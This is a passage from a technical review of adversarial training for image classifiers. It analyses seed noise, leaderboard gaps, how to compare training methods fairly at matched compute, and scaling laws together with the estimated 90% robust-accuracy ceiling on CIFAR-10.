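| Baseline | 400 | 400 | 91.12 | 63.35 | 66.70 |
| Baseline | 800 | 800 | 91.43 | 63.96 | 66.72 |
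| With alignment | 400 | 416 | 92.32 | 64.09 | 69.19 |

*Accuracy in %; robust accuracy is under AutoAttack.*

At equal epochs, alignment leads the baseline by 0.74 points under ℓ∞. It uses 4% more computation per epoch, so a baseline given the same computation would train for 416 epochs. Doubling the baseline's training to 800 epochs added 0.61 points, and at that rate 16 more epochs would add about 0.03. Alignment's lead at equal computation is therefore about 0.7 points. It leads the 800-epoch baseline by only 0.13 points, but uses 52% as much computation.

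Whether these leads are real depends partly on how much results vary between training runs with different random seeds. Huang and colleagues ran the new method three times and found a standard deviation of 0.04 points, which is probably too low. Three runs give a very rough estimate, and the true value could plausibly be up to six times as large. When Huang and colleagues changed only the noise level used to extract the diffusion features, the standard deviations were 0.21, 0.10 and 0.06. Pooling all four gives about 0.12, which matches the 0.12 that Wang and colleagues found for the baseline recipe.

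The baseline figures have no standard deviation of their own and seem to come from single runs. With a standard deviation of 0.12 for each run, the standard error of the difference between one baseline run and the mean of three new ones is

$$\sqrt{0.12^2 + \frac{0.12^2}{3}} \approx 0.14 .$$

The 0.74-point lead is more than five standard errors, so it can't be due to seed noise. The 0.13-point lead is less than one standard error, so the new method and the 800-epoch baseline are tied.

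Considering sampling error in the test images supports the same judgement. A lead of 0.74 points is 74 images out of 10,000, which exceeds two standard errors if the two networks' results differ on fewer than about 1,370 images. A lead of 13 images would exceed two standard errors only if their results differed on no more than about 42 images, which is very unlikely for two separately trained networks.

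Alignment appears to match the baseline's ℓ∞ robustness at about half the training cost. The exact saving is hard to estimate because the baseline improves so slowly with training cost that an error of 0.14 points in robust accuracy changes the estimated saving by about 17%.

However, alignment provides gains beyond those from longer training. Doubling the baseline's epochs raised its ℓ2 accuracy by 0.02 points and its clean accuracy by 0.31, while alignment raised ℓ2 accuracy by 2.49 points and clean accuracy by 1.20. With Stable Diffusion's features instead of EDM's, alignment falls short of the 800-epoch baseline under ℓ∞ but still gains about 2 points under ℓ2.

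Huang and colleagues compare two baseline training lengths, but only on CIFAR-10. Their CIFAR-100 and ImageNet results use one length per setting, so we don't know how much of those gains the baseline would match with longer training.

### How much seeds matter in other settings

Seed noise depends heavily on the method and the dataset:

| Training | Standard deviation over three runs |
|---|---|
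| PGD with weight averaging, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.15 |
| PGD with weight averaging, CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.17 |
| PGD with weight averaging, Tiny-ImageNet, PreActResNet-18 | 0.16 |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet, real images only | 0.02 |
| ConvNeXt-B, ImageNet, real images only | 0.44 |
| FGSM-RS, CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 5.33 |

*Percentage points of AutoAttack accuracy. The ImageNet rows come from Huang and colleagues and the others from Pan and Yao.*

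For multi-step training on small images, it is reasonable to assume a standard deviation of 0.15 points between runs. With three runs of each method, the difference between two methods then has a standard error of 0.12 points, so a quarter of a point is about the smallest gap worth believing. Detecting a gap of 0.1 points at two standard errors would take 18 runs of each method. Single-step methods need more runs because some runs may collapse, which an average would hide.

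Differences between implementations can be far larger than seed noise. Debenedetti and colleagues tried to reproduce a WRN-70-16 that Gowal and colleagues had trained on CIFAR-10 with 1 million generated images. They wrote their own training code, followed the published settings and checked the released code, but reached 59.92% robust accuracy instead of the reported 63.58% and never found the cause. The 3.66-point gap is about 30 times the seed noise that Wang and colleagues measured. Copying a baseline's accuracy from its paper is therefore risky even when the settings appear to match, and running both methods in the same code is much safer.

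### Taking apart a leaderboard gap

RobustBench lists four WRN-70-16 models for CIFAR-100 that show how much the training data and recipe can matter for a single architecture.

| Training images | Year | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 only | 2020 | 60.86 | 30.03 |
| 1 million generated | 2021 | 63.56 | 34.64 |
| Extra real photographs | 2020 | 69.15 | 36.88 |
| 50 million generated | 2023 | 75.22 | 42.67 |

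*Accuracy in %; robust accuracy is under AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255.*

It is tempting to say that generated images add 12.64 points, the gap between the first and last rows. But the developers changed several other things too. Wang and colleagues also trained the same network with 1 million EDM images, which splits the gap into three steps:

| Step | Gain | Training epochs | What changed besides the epochs |
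|---|---|---|---|
| 30.03 → 34.64 | 4.61 | 200 → 800 | 1 million DDPM images; stronger augmentation |
| 34.64 → 38.69 | 4.05 | 800 → 400 | EDM instead of DDPM; more reliable labels; other training settings |
| 38.69 → 42.67 | 3.98 | 400 → 2,000 | 50 million images instead of 1 million; fewer real images per batch |

The middle step is the easiest to interpret. Better images and labels are the likely cause of the gain, because the number of epochs halved and so longer training can't explain it.

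In the last step, the gains from extra images and extra training probably depend on each other. On CIFAR-10 with a WRN-28-10, going from 1 million to 50 million images at 400 epochs raised robust accuracy by only 1.18 points, and doubling the epochs with 1 million images raised it by 0.61. With 20 million images, going from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised it by 3.46 points, or about 1.3 per doubling. Doubling the epochs gains more when there are more images, so we can't assign each factor a fixed share of the 3.98 points.

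The first step combines generated images with augmentation and longer training, and CIFAR-10 results help to separate their effects. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* (Rebuffi, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) improved augmentation without adding images and raised the best CIFAR-10 result from 57.14% to 60.07%. *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* also added generated images and reached 64.20%. So 2.93 of the 7.06 points gained, or 41%, came without generated images. The same share on CIFAR-100 would be 1.9 of the 4.61 points, but the proportion may differ there.

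Even the 41% depends on the order in which the changes are added. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 table has two WRN-70-16 models trained with extra real photographs, one from 2020 at 65.87% and one from 2021 with the newer augmentation at 66.56%. The newer augmentation therefore adds at most 0.69 points with extra images, compared with 2.93 without them. Augmentation and extra images both reduce overfitting, so whichever is added second has less overfitting left to reduce. A paper that adds both at once can't show how much each contributed unless it also includes models trained with each one alone.

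The photographs seem to help more than the first generated images, with a gain of 6.85 points over the CIFAR-100-only model. This is one of the cleaner comparisons in the table because both models come from the same paper. But the photographs also add information from outside CIFAR-100, so this comparison measures something different from the generated-image rows.

The gain from the newer training recipe also depends on network size. On CIFAR-100, a WRN-28-10 has 32.06% robust accuracy with the 2021 recipe and 38.83% with the 2023 recipe, a gain of 6.77 points. The WRN-70-16 gains 8.03 points. This increases the larger network's lead from 2.58 to 3.84 points, so a comparison using the older recipe would have understated its advantage.

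If all the models used ten attack steps, training the 42.67% model took ten times as much computation as training the 30.03% model, plus the computation needed to generate 50 million images. The leaderboard result shows what is achievable, but a developer with a tenth of the computation can't use it to choose a recipe.

### Equal epochs, equal data or equal compute

There are three common ways to make a comparison fair, and they can favour different methods.

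The simplest way to compare methods is to train each for the same number of epochs. This works well if the methods use the same network and about the same compute per image, as alignment and its baseline do. Otherwise it favours whichever method uses more compute per image. For example, GradAlign takes about three times as long per epoch as FGSM-RS, so equal epochs would give it about three times the training budget.

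"Equal data" can mean that both methods have the same images available, or that both process the same number of images. Having the same images available is essential for a claim about a new loss or attack, because better images alone can add several points. It also matters when photographs are scarce, as in medical imaging. Processing the same number of images is equivalent to training for the same number of epochs.

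Comparing methods at equal compute is fairest for a developer who has to pay for the training. On small datasets, however, forcing a baseline that needs little compute to use the whole training budget could lower its robust accuracy through robust overfitting. Treating the budget as a maximum and letting each method use its best training length within it avoids this problem.

For most method papers, the strongest comparison is one where both methods use the same images and have the same maximum compute. If the claim is that a larger generated set helps, the images have to differ, and the compute used to generate images should count toward the total.

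### When the curves cross

The winner at one training budget can lose at another. Published CIFAR-10 results for WideResNets and a vision transformer seem to show this:

| Network | Generated images | Epochs | Training FLOPs | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 20 million | 2,400 | 3.4 × 10¹⁹ | 67.31 |
| ViT-B/2 | 20 million | 500 | 2.9 × 10¹⁹ | 66.41 |
| WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 2,000 | 2.1 × 10²⁰ | 70.69 |
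| ViT-B/2 | 50 million | 2,000 | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 71.31 |

*AutoAttack accuracy in % from Huang and colleagues' comparison, without alignment. The FLOPs are estimates that put all networks on the same counting convention and assume 27 forward passes per image.*

In the smaller pair, the WideResNet leads by 0.90 points. It also used slightly more compute, but given how quickly WRN-28-10 improves with training, the extra compute explains only about 0.3 points of that lead. In the larger pair, the transformer leads by 0.62 points with little more than half the compute. Which family looks better therefore depends on the training budget at which they are compared.

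The evidence for this crossing is suggestive but inconclusive, because the two WideResNets differ in size, no run was repeated with a different seed, and the WRN-70-16 may be too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a smaller WRN-82-8 with the same compute as the WRN-70-16 but with better generated images, and it reached 71.59%.

Curves can also converge without crossing. For ViT-B/2, Huang and colleagues' alignment adds 1.27 points after 500 epochs with 20 million images, but only 0.72 after 2,000 epochs with 50 million. A method that helps at a small training budget may help much less at a larger one, so a gain at one budget is weak evidence about the gain at any other.

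### A protocol for a fair comparison

The following protocol tests whether a new training method is better than a baseline across training budgets.

1. Fix the threat model, the test images, the network and the available training images. Implement both methods in the same code. If the new method requires a different network, tune the baseline's network as well.

2. Choose at least three training budgets, each about four times the last. For example, a baseline could train for 50, 200 and 800 epochs. This is less expensive than it sounds, because the two shorter runs add only 31% to the cost of the longest. Adjust the new method's epochs so that its total cost matches at each point.

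3. Run each training length from the start with its own learning-rate schedule. Most current schedules lower the learning rate almost to zero by the end. A checkpoint from epoch 200 of an 800-epoch run still has a high learning rate, so it will usually look worse than a completed 200-epoch run. The best settings also change with length. In their search on CIFAR-10, Bartoldson and colleagues settled on a learning rate of 0.3 for up to 10 million training images, 0.2 for up to 200 million and 0.1 for 300 million. They also doubled the batch size from 1,024 to 2,048 above 10 million images.

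4. Give both methods the same number of tuning trials and the same choices for shared settings such as weight decay. Choose between the trials on held-out training images. If a developer tries 20 equally good settings, with a seed standard deviation of 0.12, and reports the one with the best test score, chance alone adds about 0.22 points on average. Real differences between settings can add far more. Huang and colleagues chose their alignment strength on CIFAR-100 and then kept it for most other experiments, which limits this problem. Their default noise level wasn't the best on the CIFAR-10 test set either, which is a good sign that they hadn't picked it for its test score.

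5. Use a cheaper attack for tuning and AutoAttack for the final models. Bartoldson and colleagues used a 40-step PGD attack for their scaling experiments, which gave accuracies about 1 point higher than AutoAttack. That is acceptable for choosing settings within one method, but not for comparing losses, as MART's results show.

6. Train at least three seeds of each method and publish every result, not just the mean. If that is too expensive at the largest training budget, run the repeats at the smaller ones and say so. The measured noise is then a rough guide to the noise in the long runs.

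7. Plot robust accuracy against total training cost, with cost on a logarithmic scale, and do the same for clean accuracy. Mark which points include image generation and pretraining. The vertical gap between the curves shows how much accuracy the new method adds at a given cost, and the horizontal gap shows how much computation it saves at a given accuracy.

The full protocol is realistic on CIFAR but difficult on ImageNet. A developer who has the compute for one 100-epoch ImageNet run of each method can add a 25-epoch run of each with 25% more compute. If the new method's lead shrinks sharply from 25 to 100 epochs, the developer should not claim that the lead will persist in longer training.

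## How robust accuracy grows with compute, data and model size

Few developers can afford to train at the largest budget that interests them, so researchers estimate the results of larger runs with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many finished training runs. These formulas predict a run's result from its compute, number of training images or number of parameters. The two main laws for adversarially trained image classifiers were both fitted on CIFAR-10. In both, robust accuracy grows slowly with compute, and the more detailed one also predicts that it will level off near 90%. The evidence for slow growth is much better than the evidence for the 90% limit.

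### Fitting a law and testing it

The simplest scaling law is a power law, $y = Cx^{k}$. Taking logarithms gives a straight line, $\log y = \log C + k\log x$. Least squares finds the line closest to the measured runs. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) fits the loss of language models against compute this way. If the loss is 1.00, 0.80 and 0.64 at 1, 10 and 100 units of compute, the slope $k$ is −0.097 and the predicted loss at 1,000 units is 0.51.

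A scaling law should predict runs left out of the fit, because a close match to the runs used to fit it is weak evidence for it. If the researcher leaves out a random third of the runs, most of them will have close neighbours in the fit, so the test only shows that the law can interpolate. Leaving out the largest runs tests extrapolation, which is what people usually want a law for.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) used the harder test on adversarially trained text classifiers. It fitted the compute needed to reduce an attack's success rate to 10% without using the largest model, and the 95% prediction interval for that model contained both observed ranges. The training recipe also mattered, since no model of any size reached the 10% target after training against a weaker attack.

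### More FLOPs with few images

Debenedetti and colleagues trained 320 models on CIFAR-10. They varied the size of the WideResNet (from WRN-28-10 to WRN-70-16), the loss, the activation function and the number of attack steps (from 1 to 10). Some runs used 1 million generated images and others none, and all lasted 100 or 400 epochs. They divided the range of training FLOPs into 19 bins, kept the best AutoAttack accuracy in each, and fitted

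$$\text{accuracy} = C \times \text{FLOPs}^{\,0.01}.$$

With this exponent, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by $10^{0.01} = 1.023$, which would take a model from 60% to 61.4%. The published exponent has only one significant digit, so the gain could be from 0.7 to 2.1 points. The fit is also loose, with an R² of 0.76.

That rounding makes long extrapolations useless. Raising robust accuracy from 60% to 90% would take about 4 × 10¹⁷ times the compute if the exponent is 0.01, but 5 × 10¹¹ times if it is 0.015. A power law also eventually exceeds 100% accuracy, so it can hold only over a limited range.

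The exponent is low partly because the supply of images is small. When Wang and colleagues trained a WRN-28-10 for longer on 20 million generated images, the gain corresponded to an exponent of about 0.03. Debenedetti and colleagues also found that their models scaled better with generated images than without.

A second predictor, built from decision trees, estimated a model's robust accuracy from its settings. It did well on a held-out 30% of the configurations, though this was the easier kind of test. The most informative settings were generated data, the loss and the number of parameters. The loss and weight averaging made a large difference in training without generated images, but they mattered less, and network size mattered more, once generated images were added. A developer who tests a new loss only on the original photographs may therefore overestimate what it adds to a modern recipe.

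### A formula that includes image quality

Bartoldson and colleagues carried out 238 training runs on CIFAR-10, using more than 10²² FLOPs in total. To fit their laws, they trained eight WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images. The images came from seven sets with FIDs between 35.54 (poor) and 1.65 (very good). Almost every image appeared only once in a run, so a larger dataset also meant longer training. With their fitted constants, the main formula is

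$$L = \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}} + \frac{9.89\,q^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}} + 0.48\,q^{0.16}, \qquad q = 1 + \text{FID}.$$

$L$ is the TRADES loss on test images under a 40-step PGD attack, $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ is the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the dataset grows. The third is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large network and infinite data. Lower-quality images raise the third term and shrink the second, so adding more of them helps less.

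Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the main constants to runs on the best image set, then the two exponents of $q$ to runs on three other sets. The formula then closely predicted the losses on two held-out sets, whose FIDs were 1.76 and 14.26. It fitted the worst set poorly, and they needed a more complicated formula to cover all seven.

Their record model provides a harder test, because it is larger than any network in the fit and trained on five times as many images. It is a WRN-94-16 with 366 million parameters, trained on 500 million images with an average FID of about 1.75. The prediction goes as follows:

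1. The quality factor is $q = 2.75$.
2. The size term is $6.69/(3.66\times10^{8})^{0.24} = 0.0589$.
3. The data term is $9.89 \times 2.75^{-0.28}/(5\times10^{8})^{0.23} = 0.0744$.
4. The floor is $0.48 \times 2.75^{0.16} = 0.5643$.
5. The sum is $L = 0.6976$. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a fitted line, accuracy $= 1.2575 - 0.7496L$, which gives 73.5%.

Accuracy under their PGD attack is about 1 point higher than under AutoAttack, so the formula predicts roughly 72.5% under AutoAttack. The model reached 73.71%, with 93.68% clean accuracy. The 1.2-point error is small for such a long extrapolation. Rounding in the published constants can shift the prediction by about a point, and the training run also mixed in one CIFAR-10 photograph for every seven generated images, which the formula does not account for.

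The record run used about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOPs, almost seven times as many as the previous best WideResNet recipe, and its robust accuracy was 3 points higher. According to the formula, the next tenfold increase in compute would add about 2.4 points and the one after that about 1.8, if image quality did not improve.

### Smaller networks and more images

With a fixed amount of compute, doubling the network's size means halving the number of training images. The formula's exponents for size and data are almost equal, so the loss is lowest when the size and data terms are about equal.

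The earlier record holder, the WRN-70-16 trained by Wang and colleagues, was far from this balance. Its 267 million parameters and 100 million processed images give a size term of 0.064 and a data term of 0.107. The network was too large for its compute, for which the formula's optimum is about 95 million parameters and 280 million images.

Bartoldson and colleagues tested this advice by training a WRN-82-8, which has 79 million parameters, with the same training compute. It reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, compared with 70.69% for the larger network, and used less than a third of the FLOPs to classify an image. They also matched the old record with 20% less training compute. According to the formula, the better balance accounts for only about 0.4 points of the 0.9-point gain, so better generated images and training noise may explain the rest.

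When fitting the formula, Bartoldson and colleagues had excluded networks with fewer than 100 million parameters that were trained on more than 10 million good images, because the smallest of these did worse than the formula predicted. The WRN-82-8 fell in this range, which made it a risky choice, but it still did well.

The best balance between network size and the amount of training data depends on image quality. In a separate analysis of the best run at each level of compute, the ideal network size grew as compute to the power 0.73 with the worst images and 0.56 with good ones. More poor images soon stop helping, so extra compute is better used on a larger network. A network half the ideal size needs only about 10% more training compute to reach the same loss, which is worthwhile for a model that will classify many images.

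### Where the 90% ceiling comes from

With an infinite network, infinite data and perfect generated images (an FID of zero), only the floor of 0.48 remains, which corresponds to 89.8% accuracy on the conversion line. Bartoldson and colleagues report this as the ceiling. At an FID of 1.75, the same calculation gives a ceiling of 83.5%. They estimate that even with perfect images, reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰ FLOPs, roughly 700 million times the compute of their record run.

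The 89.8% ceiling is rough. The more complicated formula has a loss floor of 0.52, which lowers the ceiling to 86.8%. The line used to convert loss to accuracy is a bigger problem. The lowest loss among the runs used for the main fit was about 0.73, so estimating the ceiling requires extending the line well beyond the measurements. The line must also bend somewhere, because it gives 126% accuracy at zero loss.

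Bartoldson and colleagues sought independent support from human judgements. AutoAttack had fooled their record model on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of their research group classified the attacked versions of these images and then the originals, rating their confidence each time. On average, they classified about 64% of the attacked versions correctly. If people also classified the other 7,371 images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%.

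Some attacked images no longer show the labelled object, such as a horse that now looks like a dog. Bartoldson and colleagues had GPT-4 classify the attacked images as well, and counted an image as valid if at least two of the four judges, or one confident person, gave the original label. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. On 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class. Leaving out the invalid images raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%.

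### Does the human study confirm the ceiling?

The agreement between the two figures near 90% means less than it seems to. The attack was designed to fool the network, and one designed to fool people might make them misclassify more images. The assumption about the other 7,371 images is also untested. If such an attack did fool people more often, or if the assumption is wrong, true human accuracy would be lower than 90.46%.

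People misclassify some small, blurry photographs even without an attack. Bartoldson and colleagues report that accuracy on the attacked images was 25% lower than on the originals. People must therefore have misclassified 11% of the originals if the 25% is in percentage points, or 15% if it is a relative drop. That is 300 to 400 errors, compared with about 950 on the attacked versions, so the attack explains only about 6 of the 9.5 percentage points that people lose.

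A score above 90% is mathematically possible. RobustBench counts a prediction as correct if it matches the original label, even if people would label the attacked image differently. Two originals with different labels can produce the same attacked image only if they are within 2ε of each other, which is 0.063 at ε = 8/255. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) found that CIFAR-10 images from different classes are at least 0.212 apart under ℓ∞ within the training set, and at least 0.220 apart between the test and training sets. A classifier could therefore keep the original label for every permitted change to these images.

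That doesn't mean anyone could train such a classifier. *Adversarial Feature Alignment* (2024) points out that an image can be far from every other class and still have its nearest neighbour in one of them. A classifier that learns from similar images might therefore misclassify it. Unseen images could also be closer together than those in the dataset.

The human study shows that a perturbation of 8/255 can change what people see in at least some CIFAR-10 images, which undermines the usual reason for choosing that limit. But 1,902 of the record model's 2,629 failures were on images that still counted as valid, so the limit alone doesn't explain why current models fail.

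### How much data robustness needs

A robust classifier can exist but be impossible to learn from the available data. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, prove this with an artificial example. Each input has many large features, each either +1 or −1, and one tiny feature. A fixed but arbitrary table assigns a label to every combination of the large features, and the sign of the tiny feature always matches that label.

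An ordinary classifier can be 100% accurate by reading only the tiny feature. An attacker can erase that feature with a tiny change, so a robust classifier has to learn the table. With 50,000 training examples, the proof uses 22 large features, which have about 4.2 million combinations. The training set covers at most 1.2% of them, and the classifier can only guess the rest. Its average robust accuracy is therefore at most 50.6%, although a perfect robust classifier exists. Each additional large feature doubles the size of the table, so the data needed grows exponentially with the number of large features.

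CIFAR-10 has a similar but less extreme structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which its images vary most, leaving about 2% of the variation. An ordinary network reached 85% clean accuracy on what remained, while a robust one reached only 9% robust accuracy. Much of the information that ordinary networks can use is therefore too faint to survive an attack.

They also trained networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured certified robust accuracy against perturbations with an ℓ2 norm of at most 36/255 (0.14). Each time they halved the dataset, they doubled the epochs, so total compute stayed constant. Each doubling of the data added about 5 percentage points. Extra compute on a fixed dataset helped much less, with diminishing gains. The networks could fit the training images robustly, so capacity didn't limit their robust accuracy on test images.

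Gains of 5 points per doubling can't continue indefinitely. On CIFAR-100, robust accuracy barely rose at first, then grew steadily with each doubling, while on MNIST it levelled off near the maximum. Bartoldson and colleagues' formula predicts the same slowing on CIFAR-10. For a WRN-70-16 trained on their best images, the predicted gain is 2.4 points from 5 to 10 million images but only 1.2 from 100 to 200 million.

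### Billions of images without adversarial training

*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* seems to reach the opposite conclusion about data. It tested 36 existing models on ImageNet photographs altered with colour shifts, geometric masks, pasted objects, artificial corruptions and changes of style. It measured the attack success rate, the share of initially correct predictions that the alterations made wrong. This rate fell by 3.2 points for every tenfold increase in training images and by 13.4 points for every tenfold increase in parameters.

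Larger models usually have larger training sets, so each of these figures includes some of the other's effect. A joint fit gives

$$\text{success rate} = 137.67 - 0.46\log_{10}(\text{images}) - 12.53\log_{10}(\text{parameters}).$$

Going from 1.2 million to 22 billion images would lower the success rate by 13.5 points according to the first fit, but by only 2 points according to the joint fit. The models also differ in training method and data quality, so even the joint fit doesn't isolate the effect of dataset size.

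The two studies measure different kinds of robustness. Prach and Lampert train networks for robustness and require a proof that no small change to an image can alter the prediction. The 36 models were trained normally and tested on large, visible changes that were not optimised against the individual model. A model can do well on that test and still have no robust accuracy. In Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues' comparison, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of a normally trained Swin-B to zero with perturbations of 1/255. The billion-image results therefore can't predict how much adversarial training would gain from more data.

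### Using the laws on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet

As of October 2026, nobody seems to have published a scaling law that predicts the AutoAttack accuracy of adversarially trained models on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet. In the closest recent work, *LipNeXt* (2026) reports clear gains in certified accuracy on ImageNet from deeper and wider networks, up to billions of parameters, but doesn't address AutoAttack accuracy. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) finds that robust error falls with more training images on CIFAR-10 and Tiny-ImageNet, but tests only one size of transformer, under a non-standard perturbation limit. Huang and colleagues used only one size of generated set each for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which isn't enough to fit a curve.

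The trend probably holds on other datasets. More generated images and longer training together raised the robust accuracy of Wang and colleagues' WRN-70-16 by 3.98 points on CIFAR-100, compared with 5.15 on CIFAR-10. The AdvXL results in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* suggest that large increases in scale help on ImageNet too. Network size and data should probably grow together when the images are good.

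The constants almost certainly don't carry over to ImageNet, which has far more classes and a smaller perturbation limit. The floor of 0.48 and the line that converts loss to accuracy come from a problem with ten distinct classes and a perturbation limit of 8/255.

Even on CIFAR-10, the constants depend on the architecture. Wu and colleagues' ViT-L/2 beats the WRN-94-16 by 1.26 points. Its run probably took about 2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, judging from relative training times, but the WideResNet formula predicts a gain of only about 0.4 points from the extra compute.

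The human limit would also have to be measured again on each benchmark. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025) shows attacks within 8/255 that make a house look like a road and the sea look like a mountain. These are CIFAR-100 classes, so the problem extends beyond CIFAR-10, but the note doesn't report how often it happens. On ImageNet, *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* (2019) shows that an attack at 16/255 can erase the kerb beside a bobsled and add faint objects to a white background. Invalid images may be much rarer at 4/255, the limit now used on ImageNet.

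A developer who needs predictions for a larger benchmark has to fit a new law. The formula has five constants even when image quality is fixed, so three or four runs can't determine them. Training three network sizes on each of three dataset sizes gives nine runs, which leaves eight for the fit if the largest is held out. This is feasible on CIFAR-100 with small networks, but on ImageNet it would take more compute than most groups use for a whole paper.
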